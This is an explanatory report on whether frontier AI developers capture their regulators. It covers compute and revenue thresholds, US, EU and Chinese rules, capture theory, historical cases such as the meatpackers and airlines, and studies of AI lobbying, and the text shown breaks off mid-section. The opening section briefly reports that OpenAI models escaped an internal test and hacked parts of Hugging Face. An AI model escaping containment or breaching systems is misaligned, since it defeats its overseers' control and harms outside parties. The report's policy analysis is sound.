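# Regulatory Capture by Frontier AI Developers and the Case for Mandatory Model Registration

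## Frontier AI companies and the rules that apply to them

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, which power today's chatbots, coding assistants and software agents. Since 2023, China, the European Union and several US states have adopted rules for such models, and the US Congress now has three substantial proposals before it. The companies take part in the rule-making by lobbying legislators, signing voluntary commitments with governments, and publishing safety policies that several of the new laws closely resemble. Critics call the result regulatory capture, meaning policy that goes against the public interest because of the regulated industry's influence on policymakers. Some want governments to keep a compulsory register of advanced models, so that officials at least know who is building what. Others would hand oversight to private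 or mixed bodies outside government, which leaves open who would oversee those bodies.

### The models and the companies behind them

A general-purpose model is a single large neural network trained on text, code, images and other data to handle many kinds of task, from translation to programming. Frontier models are the most advanced ones at a given time. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, describes them as "the largest and most capable systems". A loose definition is hard to avoid because a model that led the field in 2023 would be unremarkable now.

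Few companies can afford to develop frontier models. The main American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, which Elon Musk founded. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot are among the leaders in China, and France's Mistral is the best-known European developer. Because there are so few companies, their leaders can deal with a government in person. In September 2026 the heads of the five American developers and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a one-page accord on safety with President Trump.

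Two events in 2026 did much to push legislators towards binding rules. In April, Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities across major operating systems without human help. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an internal test, reached the open internet and hacked into parts of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to *AI Legislative Status*, a summary of pending bills by the law firm Buchanan, the Hugging Face episode left many in Congress "scurrying" to pass legislation.

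Most American frontier developers keep their best models on their own servers and sell access through a website or a programming interface. With an open-weight model, anyone can download and run the trained parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. The difference matters to regulators because the operator of a closed model can monitor its use, withdraw a version, or shut it down when an official orders it. The developer of an open-weight model can do none of this once people have downloaded copies, which they can also retrain to remove the safeguards. But open weights also let researchers and small firms build on a model without a frontier budget, so critics are quick to say that rules burdening open models protect the big closed companies. The EU AI Act partly addresses this concern by exempting openly licensed models from some of the paperwork, unless they pose what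 the Act calls systemic risk.

### Why the rules count computing power and revenue

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a rule applies. Compute is easier to measure than capability, which would be the more obvious test of which models a law should cover. Developers have to budget for compute before training, and data centres keep records of it. Capability can't be measured until a model has been trained and tested, and testers disagree about what the results mean. Compute has tracked the cost of models closely and their ability more loosely.

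Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. (FLOPS, or operations per second, measures a chip's speed.) The EU AI Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. California's threshold is ten times higher, at 10^26. Nvidia's H100, a common training chip, performs roughly 10^15 operations a second at the precision usual in training. Ten thousand H100s running constantly at that speed would reach the EU threshold in about twelve days and California's in just under four months. Real training runs take longer because chips never sustain their rated speed.

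The American figure follows one in an executive order that President Biden signed in 2023, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS of nine sets of frontier AI rules and commitments up to June 2026. Other legislators have since adopted the same number, 10^26, in a Utah bill that failed in 2026 and in the FRONTIER Act now before Congress, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

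Compute is only a proxy for capability, though. Better training methods achieve the same capability with fewer operations, and a small model trained on a large model's outputs can come surprisingly close to matching it. A fixed compute threshold therefore misses increasingly capable models over time. The EU addresses this by letting the European Commission designate a model below the threshold if it judges that the model poses systemic risk.

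Revenue tests spare universities and start-ups, and put the heavier duties on companies that can pay for compliance staff. California and New York use compute to define a "frontier developer" and then revenue to identify the "large frontier developers", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. California sets the revenue threshold at $500 million a year. A discussion draft circulated in the House in June 2026 included revenue in the basic definition, so a company earning $50 million or less would not have counted as a frontier developer, however large its model.

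The details of such criteria can decide whether a law covers the event that prompted it. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill from July 2026, would cover systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. But it would apply only to systems offered to others and to incidents outside structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face breach, which came to light two days before the sponsors introduced the bill, began during a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

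### Laws in force and bills pending

The state dates below follow Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie.

| Rule | Main duties for developers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Technical documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of training data; above 10^25 FLOP also risk assessment, incident reports and security | Duties in force since August 2025; the Commission has had power to fine since August 2026 |
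| China, Interim Measures for generative AI services | Security assessment and a filing with the Cyberspace Administration, for public services able to sway opinion | In force since August 2023 |
| California, SB 53 | Public safety framework; report critical incidents, normally within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Public safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours | Signed December 2025; takes effect January 2027 |
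| Illinois, SB 315 | Public safety framework; yearly independent audit | Approved in 2026; audits begin in 2028 |
| US executive order and White House accord | Testing by government before release; internal controls and outside audits | Voluntary, since June and September 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act (House) | Risk plans, incident reports, review by independent organisations | Introduced 23 July 2026; lead Democratic sponsor revising it |
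| SAFE AI Act (House) | Federal safety standards, government evaluators inside companies | Discussion draft, 2 December 2026 |
| MONITOR Act (Senate) | Federal approval before release | Introduced 3 December 2026 |

CSIS found the same core measures in nearly all the European and American laws: the developer writes a safety framework, publishes it (often with redactions), assesses the risks of its models and takes steps to reduce them. A safety framework is the company's own document on which dangers it tests for and how it responds when it finds them. In California, the state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each failure to follow its framework. The company therefore sets much of the standard that the law enforces. This may be a sensible way to regulate a fast-moving technology or a lenient one, depending on how demanding the company's framework is.

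Beyond that core, the laws differ. The American laws target catastrophes, which they define as more than 50 or 100 deaths, or over $1 billion in damage, from causes such as biological weapons, cyberattacks or, in most of the laws, loss of control over the AI itself. European regulators may also consider large-scale manipulation and violations of rights. China's filing requirement has no compute threshold and depends on public influence, so it can cover a small chatbot with a wide audience but not a much larger model used only inside a laboratory.

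Outside checking is the most contested item among the states. Legislators in California and New York dropped requirements for independent evaluation from their bills. Under California's final text, developers need only disclose whether they used outside evaluators. Illinois kept a compulsory audit. CSIS observed that the heaviest state bills failed while "more modest approaches that mirror industrial practice have become law". The clearest case is California's SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024 after strong industry opposition. CSIS concluded in mid-2026 that the shutdown idea had lost its support, but weeks later a Democrat and a Republican sponsored the Kill Switch bill.

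### Voluntary commitments in Washington and a new Congress

The United States has no federal statute on frontier models. Trump's Executive Order 14409, of 2 June 2026, set up a voluntary vetting scheme. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department, tests models before release under agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The September accord added commitments to internal controls, a team to check them, outside auditors, and a board committee to act on the auditors' findings. The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, as Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes, although Trump called it "morally binding". After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said that the signatories would hire an external auditor by the end of the month and have minimum internal standards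 in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

"Voluntary" may understate the pressure on the companies. On 12 June the government used export controls to bar people who are not US citizens from two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, which showed that it had other ways to make companies comply. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) treats the testing scheme as de facto licensing. Outsiders have trouble judging whether that description is fair because the White House finished the scheme's framework in August but had still not published it in mid-October. It was unclear even which models the scheme covered.

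CAISI gets only $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives, and has no permanent head, according to América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, a Spanish version of an AP report. Two former officials told AP that the office had recently been asked to report informally to the White House, which worries critics who want its findings kept separate from politics. The government has also renamed it CAISSI, adding "superintelligence" to its title, though the older initials remain in use.

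Any federal statute will probably have to come from the next Congress. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that they won at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Republican leaders had mostly favoured supporting innovation over setting safeguards, and the majority's committee chairs decide which bills get a hearing. Bills that do not pass before the present Congress ends on 3 January lapse, and their sponsors must reintroduce them.

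The new Democratic majority is still too small to legislate alone. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to end debate, four more than the Democrats have, and Trump can veto what gets through. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that Trump has "bristled at anything that could hinder the industry". So far the AI bills have little Republican support. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts SAFE AI as the only bipartisan bill of the three, because one Republican, Celeste Maloy of Utah, supports it. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who co-wrote the FRONTIER Act with Democrat Lori Trahan, has not signed on to her revised version.

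All three proposals would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would displace stronger state laws. State laws will impose most of the binding requirements for some time, because most of SAFE AI would take effect only after 18 months. Even if the new Congress passed it in its first week, most of its requirements would not apply until the middle of 2028.

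If a narrower measure passes first, it will probably deal with disclosure and outside audits. Rep. Sam Liccardo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, told Saxena in September that both the large developers and safety advocates already supported these. People draw opposite lessons from such agreement. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has warned that corporations may use safety fears to lobby for rules that give them an anti-competitive "moat". Rep. Sara Jacobs, a sponsor of SAFE AI, is worried about too little regulation, and complained in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a release from her office, that at present "the companies write their own rules".

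Do the leading developers shape regulation in their own favor, and if so, are the resulting rules too strict for rivals or too lenient for the developers themselves? Would mandatory registration of advanced models give governments information they now lack, and would that information justify the burden? Would bodies outside government oversee these companies better than a public agency can?

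## What regulatory capture is and what would prove it

Accusing AI developers of regulatory capture is making a causal claim, and scholars have disagreed since the 1950s about what evidence would establish one. The disagreement matters for AI because common facts, such as a large company asking for a law it can easily afford to comply with, are near-proof of capture under some accounts and very weak evidence under others.

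### Why an industry might want regulation

The modern theory of regulatory capture dates from 1971, when the Chicago economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that, as a rule, industries acquire regulation and it works mainly for their benefit. This challenged the assumption that governments regulate industries to protect the public. Stigler allowed exceptions, such as heavy taxes on whiskey. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that the article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", although the idea has become almost inseparable from it.

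Stigler began with the power to coerce, the one resource that a state has and a company lacks. An industry might want four things from that power: subsidies, control over the entry of new rivals, restrictions on substitute products (butter producers would like to suppress margarine), and fixed prices. He thought that every industry with enough political power would seek control over entry, and he used American oil import quotas to explain why. By his figures, the quotas cost consumers at least $5 billion a year, while refiners would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion in cash. But cash would have attracted new refiners, who would have taken a share, whereas a barrier to entry keeps the gains among existing firms.

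Stigler argues that the public tolerates this because political decisions work differently from purchases. A traveller can choose between rail and air on every trip, but voters can't hold a referendum on every quota, so they give their representatives wide discretion. A few companies with a great deal at stake also organise more readily than millions of consumers who each lose a few dollars.

His main test used the weight limits that states placed on trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking short-haul freight from the railways. The limits were looser where farmers owned more trucks, where roads were better, and where railways carried freight over longer distances and so faced less competition from trucks. Together these factors accounted for about half the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks, but only a quarter for six-wheel ones. Better roads can bear heavier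 trucks, so part of the pattern has an explanation other than political influence. Texas and Louisiana let trucks serving a single railway station carry 14,000 pounds, but limited those serving two or more, and therefore competing with the railway, to 7,000. Protecting roads is a less plausible reason for this rule, because a truck does the same damage to a road whichever stations it serves.

Under Stigler's theory, small firms can benefit more from regulation than large ones. The smallest oil refiners received import quotas equal to 11.4 percent of their daily consumption, and the largest received 3.8 percent, because small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. The theory does not explain well why regulation begins or ends. An essay in ProMarket (2021), a University of Chicago publication, calls cases of industries opposing new regulation "too numerous to ignore".

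### What the regulator cannot see

Stigler said less about how officials with a duty to protect the public come to serve a firm instead. *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) offers an explanation based on unequal information. Its model has a monopoly firm, an agency that supervises it, and a Congress that sets the payments to both. The firm's cost per unit is β − e, where β is lower for a firm with more efficient technology and e is the managers' effort to cut costs. Congress sees the final cost but neither β nor e. An efficient firm can therefore pass itself off as an inefficient one, work less hard, and be paid for effort it didn't make.

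Unlike Congress, the agency has the staff and time to investigate. With some probability it discovers β, and otherwise it learns nothing. In this model it cannot forge evidence, but it can hide what it found and report that the search failed, which is worth money to an efficient firm.

Suppose a firm gains $20 million if the agency hides evidence about its technology. Favours cost the firm more than they are worth to officials, since a bribe carries legal risk and a dinner is worth less than its price. If each dollar of benefit to the officials costs the firm $1.25, it can offer them the equivalent of up to $16 million. Congress can reward the agency by at least that much for producing the evidence, or it can reduce the $20 million gain by reimbursing more of the firm's actual costs and letting the firm keep less of any saving. The second approach also gives the firm less reason to become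 efficient. Either approach costs the public money, even if no official ever accepts a favour.

In the 1991 published version, Laffont and Tirole add that an interest group has more power when it wants inefficient regulation, meaning regulation that leaves Congress uninformed. The agency in their model can help a group only by withholding evidence, so a group that would benefit from disclosure has little to gain by capturing the agency.

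Frontier AI has a similar structure. The developer learns first what its model can do, CAISI learns part of it through tests that the developer has agreed to, and Congress depends largely on both for information. The analogy has limits, because Laffont and Tirole study a single monopoly with a price to regulate. They also assume a Congress that wants only the general good, which they call an oversimplification.

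In *Regulatory Capture* (2006), the economist Ernesto Dal Bó reviews the theories and the evidence, with an emphasis on utilities. He covers this kind of model along with others in which firms offer officials future jobs, lobby by supplying information, or apply pressure. These mechanisms are plausible, and several could operate at once, but it is less clear that they regularly defeat the public interest. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss judge that the older and more extreme diagnoses "no longer have compelling evidence behind them".

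### The standard of proof

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell et al., 2024) defines regulatory capture in AI policy as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers through particular mechanisms. A bad law that no company influenced therefore does not count as capture, and neither does unsuccessful lobbying for a bad law. The mechanisms include direct advocacy, campaign donations, jobs for former officials, control over what officials know, and funding for academics who then advise governments.

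Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, had already set a stricter test. They require that regulation move away from the public interest and towards the industry's "consistently or repeatedly", and that the industry bring this about by its own intent and action. Anyone alleging capture must then do the following:

1. State what the public interest is in the case at hand, in terms definite enough that someone could show them to be wrong.
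2. Show that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the industry's.
3. Show that the industry deliberately pursued the shift, and did so effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Carpenter and Moss ask anyone alleging capture to choose an account of the public interest and defend it. They leave open whether the public interest is what majorities keep voting for or what a cost-benefit analysis recommends. Choosing an account is difficult for AI, where the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed named 14 goals for regulation. A critic who mainly wants innovation and another who mainly wants to prevent disasters can see capture in opposite features of the same statute.

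Proving a policy shift requires a baseline, either the earlier policy or the one that would otherwise have passed. Draft bills can supply it. When legislators in California and New York dropped independent evaluation from their AI bills, comparing the drafts showed what had changed, but not why it changed or whether the change harmed the public.

Most accusations of capture fail to show industry action, usually because the accuser offers evidence of a motive instead. Carpenter and Moss compare this to a murder inquiry in which neighbours overheard the victim quarrelling with his son. The quarrel makes the son a suspect, but no court would convict him on it. Their best historical example is an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the law that had created the Interstate Commerce Commission.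 Olney predicted that such a commission would increasingly take "the business and railroad view of things" as it grew older. The letter records only what one interested lawyer expected the commission to do, but scholars have quoted it ever since as evidence of capture.

Other accusations of capture rest on who gained from a rule. Stigler recommended this method, writing that a policy's true purpose "should be deduced from the actual effects". The economist Roger Noll objected that any regulation redistributes income, so a search for winners will always find some. Carpenter and Moss give the example of American limits on cotton dust in textile mills. Large firms stopped asking for changes once they had paid to comply, and the economist Kip Viscusi inferred that they valued the rule as a barrier to newcomers. He may have been right, but any federal rule is hard to change, and the public may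 simply have liked this one.

An essay from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, applies the "Bootleggers and Baptists" theory to current AI policy. The theory is named after two groups that both gained from bans on Sunday alcohol sales, the bootleggers in profit and the Baptists in principle. The essay argues that safety advocates supply the moral case for strict AI rules, while established developers benefit commercially. It says the companies have a motive, because competition is fierce, and an opportunity, because lawmakers depend on their expertise. It does not identify a rule that the companies shaped in their favor, so it explains why capture might happen without showing that it has.

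Carpenter and Moss concede that requiring proof of intent will miss some real capture. Companies do much of their persuading in private meetings, so evidence is likely to be scarcest where their influence is greatest. Wei and colleagues do not make intent a separate condition, which suits a field where the record is still short. Under either standard, a lack of evidence leaves a charge of capture unproven but doesn't clear the company.

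Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it strong when the public would do better with no regulation or a completely new system, and weak when industry influence reduces the benefits of regulation but leaves them positive overall. They expect weak capture to be common. Capture justifies abolishing regulation only if it is strong, but critics often call for abolition without making that distinction.

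### Lobbying, advice, advantage and bribery

Capture is a result that lobbying may or may not produce. A company may lobby for something that serves the public, or lobby for something harmful and fail. Counts of lobbyists and spending therefore measure effort, and don't show what it achieved on their own.

Expert advice is harder to separate from capture, because the same meeting can involve both. A developer that explains to officials how its model behaves is likely to choose the facts that suit it, but the officials may still leave better informed. Tai (2019), in *Harnessing Industry Influence*, argues that the public benefits from the information an industry produces while trying to get its way, and that insulating regulators from influence loses some of that information. *Regulatory Capture and Quality* presents a formal model of the same trade-off, in which the prospect of swaying an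 official gives the industry a reason to pay for research it would otherwise skip, so making officials immune to influence is not always the best policy. It helps to ask whether officials could check a given piece of advice against a source that the industry does not pay.

Some regulation helps large firms without anyone intending it. Suppose a safety report costs $1 million a year to prepare. A company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.01% of it on the report, while a company with $10 million spends 10%. Nearly all fixed compliance costs, including those of fire codes and financial audits, fall harder on small firms in this way. To prove capture, a critic would have to show that the report does too little good to justify the burden on small firms, and that the large firm worked to get it required.

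Corruption usually means an illegal private payment. It can occur without capture, as when a builder bribes an inspector to process a lawful permit faster, and capture can occur without any crime. Firms may even prefer the legal route. *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023) models a firm that can offer a regulator either a hidden bribe or a lucrative job later. The job can be more effective because it is public, so each hire shows officials still in office that the firm rewards leniency. In this model, a rule that allows or forbids such jobs depending on what the regulator reported usually works better than a blanket ban.

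Officials may also come to think like the industry they supervise after years of working with it, even without any payment or promise. Scholars call this cultural capture. Carpenter and Moss accept the idea but apply the same test, so a general change in intellectual fashion counts as capture only if firms set out to produce it for their own gain and it harmed the public.

### Keeping rivals out and weakening the rules

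Stigler's version of capture produces more regulation than the public needs, and its typical sign is a barrier to entry. Carpenter and Moss add corrosive capture, in which firms make regulation weaker than the law intended or the public interest requires. They think most of the plausible cases of recent decades are corrosive, including lax enforcement and federal rulings that displaced state mortgage laws. They also suggest that firms would find it easier to organise for this kind of capture, because lower regulatory costs can benefit a whole industry, while a barrier to entry divides it into winners and losers.

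The two forms of capture leave different evidence. If a rule is a barrier, established firms should support or at least defend it, would-be rivals should object, and prices or market shares should move in favour of the established firms. If firms have corroded a rule, they will have fought a stricter version, costs will have fallen for all of them, and the harm the rule was meant to prevent will continue. A developer's opposition to a bill therefore counts against the claim that the bill was a barrier protecting that developer, while a developer's call for regulation, which several have made, doesn't show that the resulting law was too weak.

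One company can do both. It might support a disclosure rule that costs it little and oppose an audit that would cost it a lot, and a critic might call the rule a barrier and the missing audit corrosion. Both charges could be true, but they need different baselines. The first depends on whether small developers would be better off without the disclosure rule, and the second on whether the public would be safer with the audit. Saying that "the companies captured AI policy" combines the two charges, so evidence for one can be mistaken for evidence for the other.

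The remedies are also opposite. Removing a rule may eliminate a barrier to entry, but if firms have weakened the rule, removing it would complete the weakening.

### The Chicago meatpackers in 1906

Historians disagree about whether Chicago's large meatpackers fought federal inspection or wanted it. Gabriel Kolko, whom Carpenter and Moss list among the pioneers of work on capture, argued in *The Triumph of Conservatism* (1963) that the big packers favoured regulation because it reassured foreign buyers and burdened small competitors most. He had good evidence for the earlier period. Several European governments had shut out American pork in the 1880s over fears of disease, and the packers welcomed the export inspections that Congress introduced in response. But the packers were not the only ones pressing for action. In a 1992 article on the origins of meat inspection, the economist Gary Libecap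 emphasised the role of local slaughterhouses, which were losing business to Chicago's refrigerated beef and spread claims that it came from diseased cattle.

The law of 1906 followed Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle*, which described filthy conditions in the Chicago plants. Investigators sent by President Theodore Roosevelt confirmed much of it. Senator Albert Beveridge proposed compulsory inspection at the packers' expense, with the date of packing on every can. The packers opposed paying for inspection and dating the cans, and their allies on the House Agriculture Committee rewrote the bill. Under the final law, taxpayers paid for the inspectors, and the cans did not have to carry a date.

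If the public interest was safe meat, the law moved policy towards it, since federal inspectors now had to pass all meat sold across state lines. But compared with Beveridge's bill, the final text favoured the industry more on cost and dating, and the packers had openly worked for both changes. That is fair evidence of weak, corrosive capture. The evidence that the law created a barrier to smaller competitors is poorer. Sanitary requirements probably cost a small interstate packer more per animal than a large one, as Kolko's argument implies. But the law left out meat sold within a single state and exempted farmers and retail butchers, so many of the smallest competitors never had to comply. Once the scandal had hurt sales, the packers did want an official stamp on their meat at low cost, and the law gave them one.

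### The airlines and the Civil Aeronautics Board

The Civil Aeronautics Board controlled fares and routes on flights between American states from 1938 to 1978. In those 40 years it approved no new trunk airline, meaning a large national carrier. Critics often cite this fact. Stigler did so in 1971, and *How Airline Markets Work...Or Do They?* (Borenstein and Rose, 2007) confirms that it remained true afterwards. The board gave the 16 existing trunk airlines rights to the routes they already flew, and by the late 1970s mergers had reduced them to 11. It did admit smaller local carriers after the Second World War, mostly to feed passengers into the trunk routes. The local carriers still had less than a tenth of domestic passenger traffic, measured in miles flown, in 1978.

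The board did not control flights within a single state, so their fares are an unusually good baseline for judging its effect. In 1965 the lawyer Michael Levine compared routes flown with the same kind of aircraft. Los Angeles to San Francisco cost $11.43 on an airline the board did not regulate, while Boston to Washington, only 59 miles longer, cost at least $24.65 on airlines it did regulate. A later study estimated that regulated fares in 1968 exceeded competitive costs by 20 to nearly 100 percent. If the public interest meant cheap travel, policy had plainly moved away from it. But the board also counted stable airlines, service to small towns and national defence as part of the public interest, and it gave weaker carriers profitable routes partly so that they would keep flying unprofitable ones. Rejecting the board's view requires arguing that those aims weren't worth the higher fares.

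Industry action is easiest to show at the start of airline regulation. According to Borenstein and Rose, the airlines "succeeded in establishing" protective regulation in 1938. Policymakers had their own reasons to agree, since the Depression had made them afraid of ruinous competition and they wanted a strong domestic industry for military purposes. The record of the next four decades is less clear. A 2011 post on the blog Technology Liberation Front infers "the very definition of regulatory capture" from the outcome alone, the absence of new competitors. Carpenter and Moss think the board comes closer to meeting their standard than any other American case, but they still call proof that industry pressure caused its decisions "elusive".

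Airline profits also fit poorly with Stigler's theory. High fares did not make the airlines unusually rich, because carriers that could not compete on price competed on service and frequent flights until their costs rose to meet the fares. The airlines sought protection, but it is hard to say that it worked mainly for their benefit when they largely spent the gains competing with one another. The business historian Richard Vietor (1990) concluded in *Contrived Competition* from the whole history that no single cause explains it. Capture also does little to explain why the controls ended. Congress abolished them in 1978 against the wishes of most of the large airlines, three years after the board's own chairman, John Robson, had proposed an experiment with open entry.

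## Studies of how AI companies influence policy

Researchers who study AI companies' influence have mostly looked for industry action, one of the three things that Carpenter and Moss require as proof of capture. They have interviewed policy experts, coded news stories and Senate hearings, and traced the sources that companies cite when they address regulators. Disclosure filings show what the companies spend. Evidence that these actions or this spending changed a policy is much rarer.

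### Seventeen interviews in early 2024

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024, when no government in the United States, Britain or the EU was yet enforcing rules on general-purpose models. The interviewees worked in Congress, universities, think tanks, advocacy groups and a philanthropic foundation, and none worked for a company developing such models. The interviewer showed each interviewee a table of influence mechanisms and asked which mattered most in AI policy.

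| Channel | What it means | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and remedies officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners, public hearings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Funding or promoting researchers whom officials consult | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding or selecting what officials learn | 9 |
| Status | Officials' deference to technical experts and famous executives | 7 |
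| Donations and gifts | Campaign money, and favours such as speaking invitations | 4 |

The experts interviewed considered it agenda-setting when companies told officials that regulation would make the United States lose a race with China, or drew attention to image and text generators and away from the use of AI in policing and surveillance. Their main example of information management was how little OpenAI disclosed about GPT-4 compared with its earlier models. Only one expert mentioned companies flooding officials with information, and none mentioned private threats.

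Most of the experts feared rules that were too weak, or no rules at all. Three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and one of them thought barriers to entry were irrelevant when a training run costs a billion dollars. Most of the experts did not believe American AI policy was already captured.

These counts reflect what informed outsiders believed. The researchers found interviewees partly through referrals, and the table of mechanisms may have prompted interviewees to name some they would not have raised themselves. Agenda-setting ranked first because the most people mentioned it, but it may not be the most effective channel.

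### One hundred news articles

News reports depend less on memory. In *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) coded 100 articles using a list of 27 mechanisms, compared with Wei and colleagues' 15. They drew 25 at random from a collection that researchers had built in a private forum. The other 75 were Reuters reports published around four events: the first global AI summit, in Britain, and the closing negotiations on the EU AI Act (October 2023 to February 2024); the Seoul summit (April to June 2024); and the Paris summit (January to March 2025). A Google News search returned 24,629 results. The team kept the 683 Reuters articles with relevant words in their titles, narrowed these to 181 by reading the titles, and sampled the 75 from those.

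Their 27 mechanisms fall into five categories:

- **Direct influence on policy**, such as lobbying, private meetings, donations and economic threats against governments.
- **Conflicting involvement**, which covers staff moving between government and companies, companies helping to write rules, and officials owning shares.
- **Market influence**, for example setting standards through a consortium or organising small firms to oppose a rule.
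- **Elusion of law**, from disregarding or misinterpreting a law to retaliation and bribery.
- **Epistemic and discourse influence**, including publicity campaigns, exaggerated claims, research funding, and governments repeating the industry's framing.

The coders recorded 249 instances, 79 in the forum articles and 170 in the Reuters articles. Eleven Reuters articles had none. The last two categories on the list were the most common. Around the Paris summit, the average article contained about three mechanisms, up from two in the earlier periods.

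In 49 articles, the team also found at least one argument that it thought served to justify capture. The most common, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 articles, and complaints about red tape in 15. Appeals to the national interest came third, and competitiveness came fourth, with 12 articles. Eight articles included both the competitiveness argument and a government adopting the industry's framing.

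Two coders read each article independently. At first, they chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, shared at least one for another 44, and had none in common for the remaining 35. They then discussed the disagreements and dropped any label they could not agree on. For example, one coder had classed a partnership between the French developer Mistral and a German defence company as economic coercion of a government, but the pair removed the label after deciding that coercion required an explicit threat. Such discussion improves the labels, but another pair of coders might well have settled on different ones.

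The choice of articles mattered even more. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the forum articles and 3% of the Reuters ones, and staff moves appeared in 24% and 5%. Researchers interested in industry influence tend to share stories about lobbying, while Reuters seldom reports routine meetings, so neither lobbying figure is a reliable measure of how common lobbying is.

The list is also broader than most definitions of capture. A company that breaks copyright law or exaggerates its product may have done nothing to influence a rule. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs, and that their results do not address causal effects on regulation. They still urge policymakers to treat capture as an emergency. Their data support the more modest conclusion that Reuters reports on AI regulation often describe companies or governments behaving in ways that could lead to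 capture.

### Hearings and the language of safety

Agenda-setting should affect how officials talk. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analysed six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, which included 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. Leach grouped passages of testimony by theme and found three beliefs that industry witnesses voiced and senators shared: AI will bring enormous benefits, its development is inevitable, and American companies advance American values by building it.

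Some of the examples suggest that senators learned from witnesses. In the first hearing, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he hoped AI would one day help to cure cancer, but added that current systems could not. In the second, the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's productive uses without that caveat.

Other examples are weaker evidence of industry influence. Leach pairs a remark by Nvidia's chief scientist, that the AI genie was out of the bottle, with Senator Cory Booker's use of the same metaphor, but Booker spoke in the first hearing and the chief scientist in the third. The largest estimate of AI's value, $14 quadrillion, came from Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who had signed a call for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. The beliefs that senators and industry share may have come from industry, or both groups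 may have taken them from the same public conversation.

Leach did all the coding alone. The paper counts ten of sixteen witnesses as coming from industry but lists 21 people, so industry supplied between just under half and nearly two thirds of the witnesses, depending on which total is used. Senators' beliefs did not determine the policies they proposed. Blumenthal said in the second hearing that a pause in AI development was not going to happen, but weeks later he and the Republican Josh Hawley proposed requiring developers of advanced models to have a licence.

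*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) examines how companies can use safety and privacy technology to limit regulation. It borrows legal scholar Tim Wu's distinction between avoiding a law and changing it. Encrypted messaging can help a company avoid a law, because a service that cannot read its users' messages cannot hand them over to an investigator. Safety testing can help companies change the law, because they can call the science of testing immature and ask legislators to wait while their own tests and voluntary commitments fill the gap.

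The evidence comes from what companies wrote. OpenAI told the US government in 2023 that methods of assessing risk were "nascent", and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a similar argument in 2024 against prescriptive rules in California's SB 1047. Google told EU officials that privacy technology would make it difficult to show compliance with the draft AI Act's rules on datasets.

Yew and Judge did not measure how often companies argue this way or whether any legislator acted on the argument. They also do not claim that the technologies fail to protect people. The argument from immaturity was largely true at the time, because tests of dangerous capabilities were new. A company's motive would be easier to judge by checking whether it keeps asking for delay as the tests improve.

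### Evidence in public comments

Comments to federal agencies are a better record than testimony in some respects, since they are written, dated and addressed to a particular proposal. For *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 13,698 comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI from ten agencies. They kept 2,664 after removing those shorter than two pages, near-duplicates from mass campaigns, and other unsuitable files. They used language models to extract each comment's citations, after checking the method against comments they had labelled by hand.

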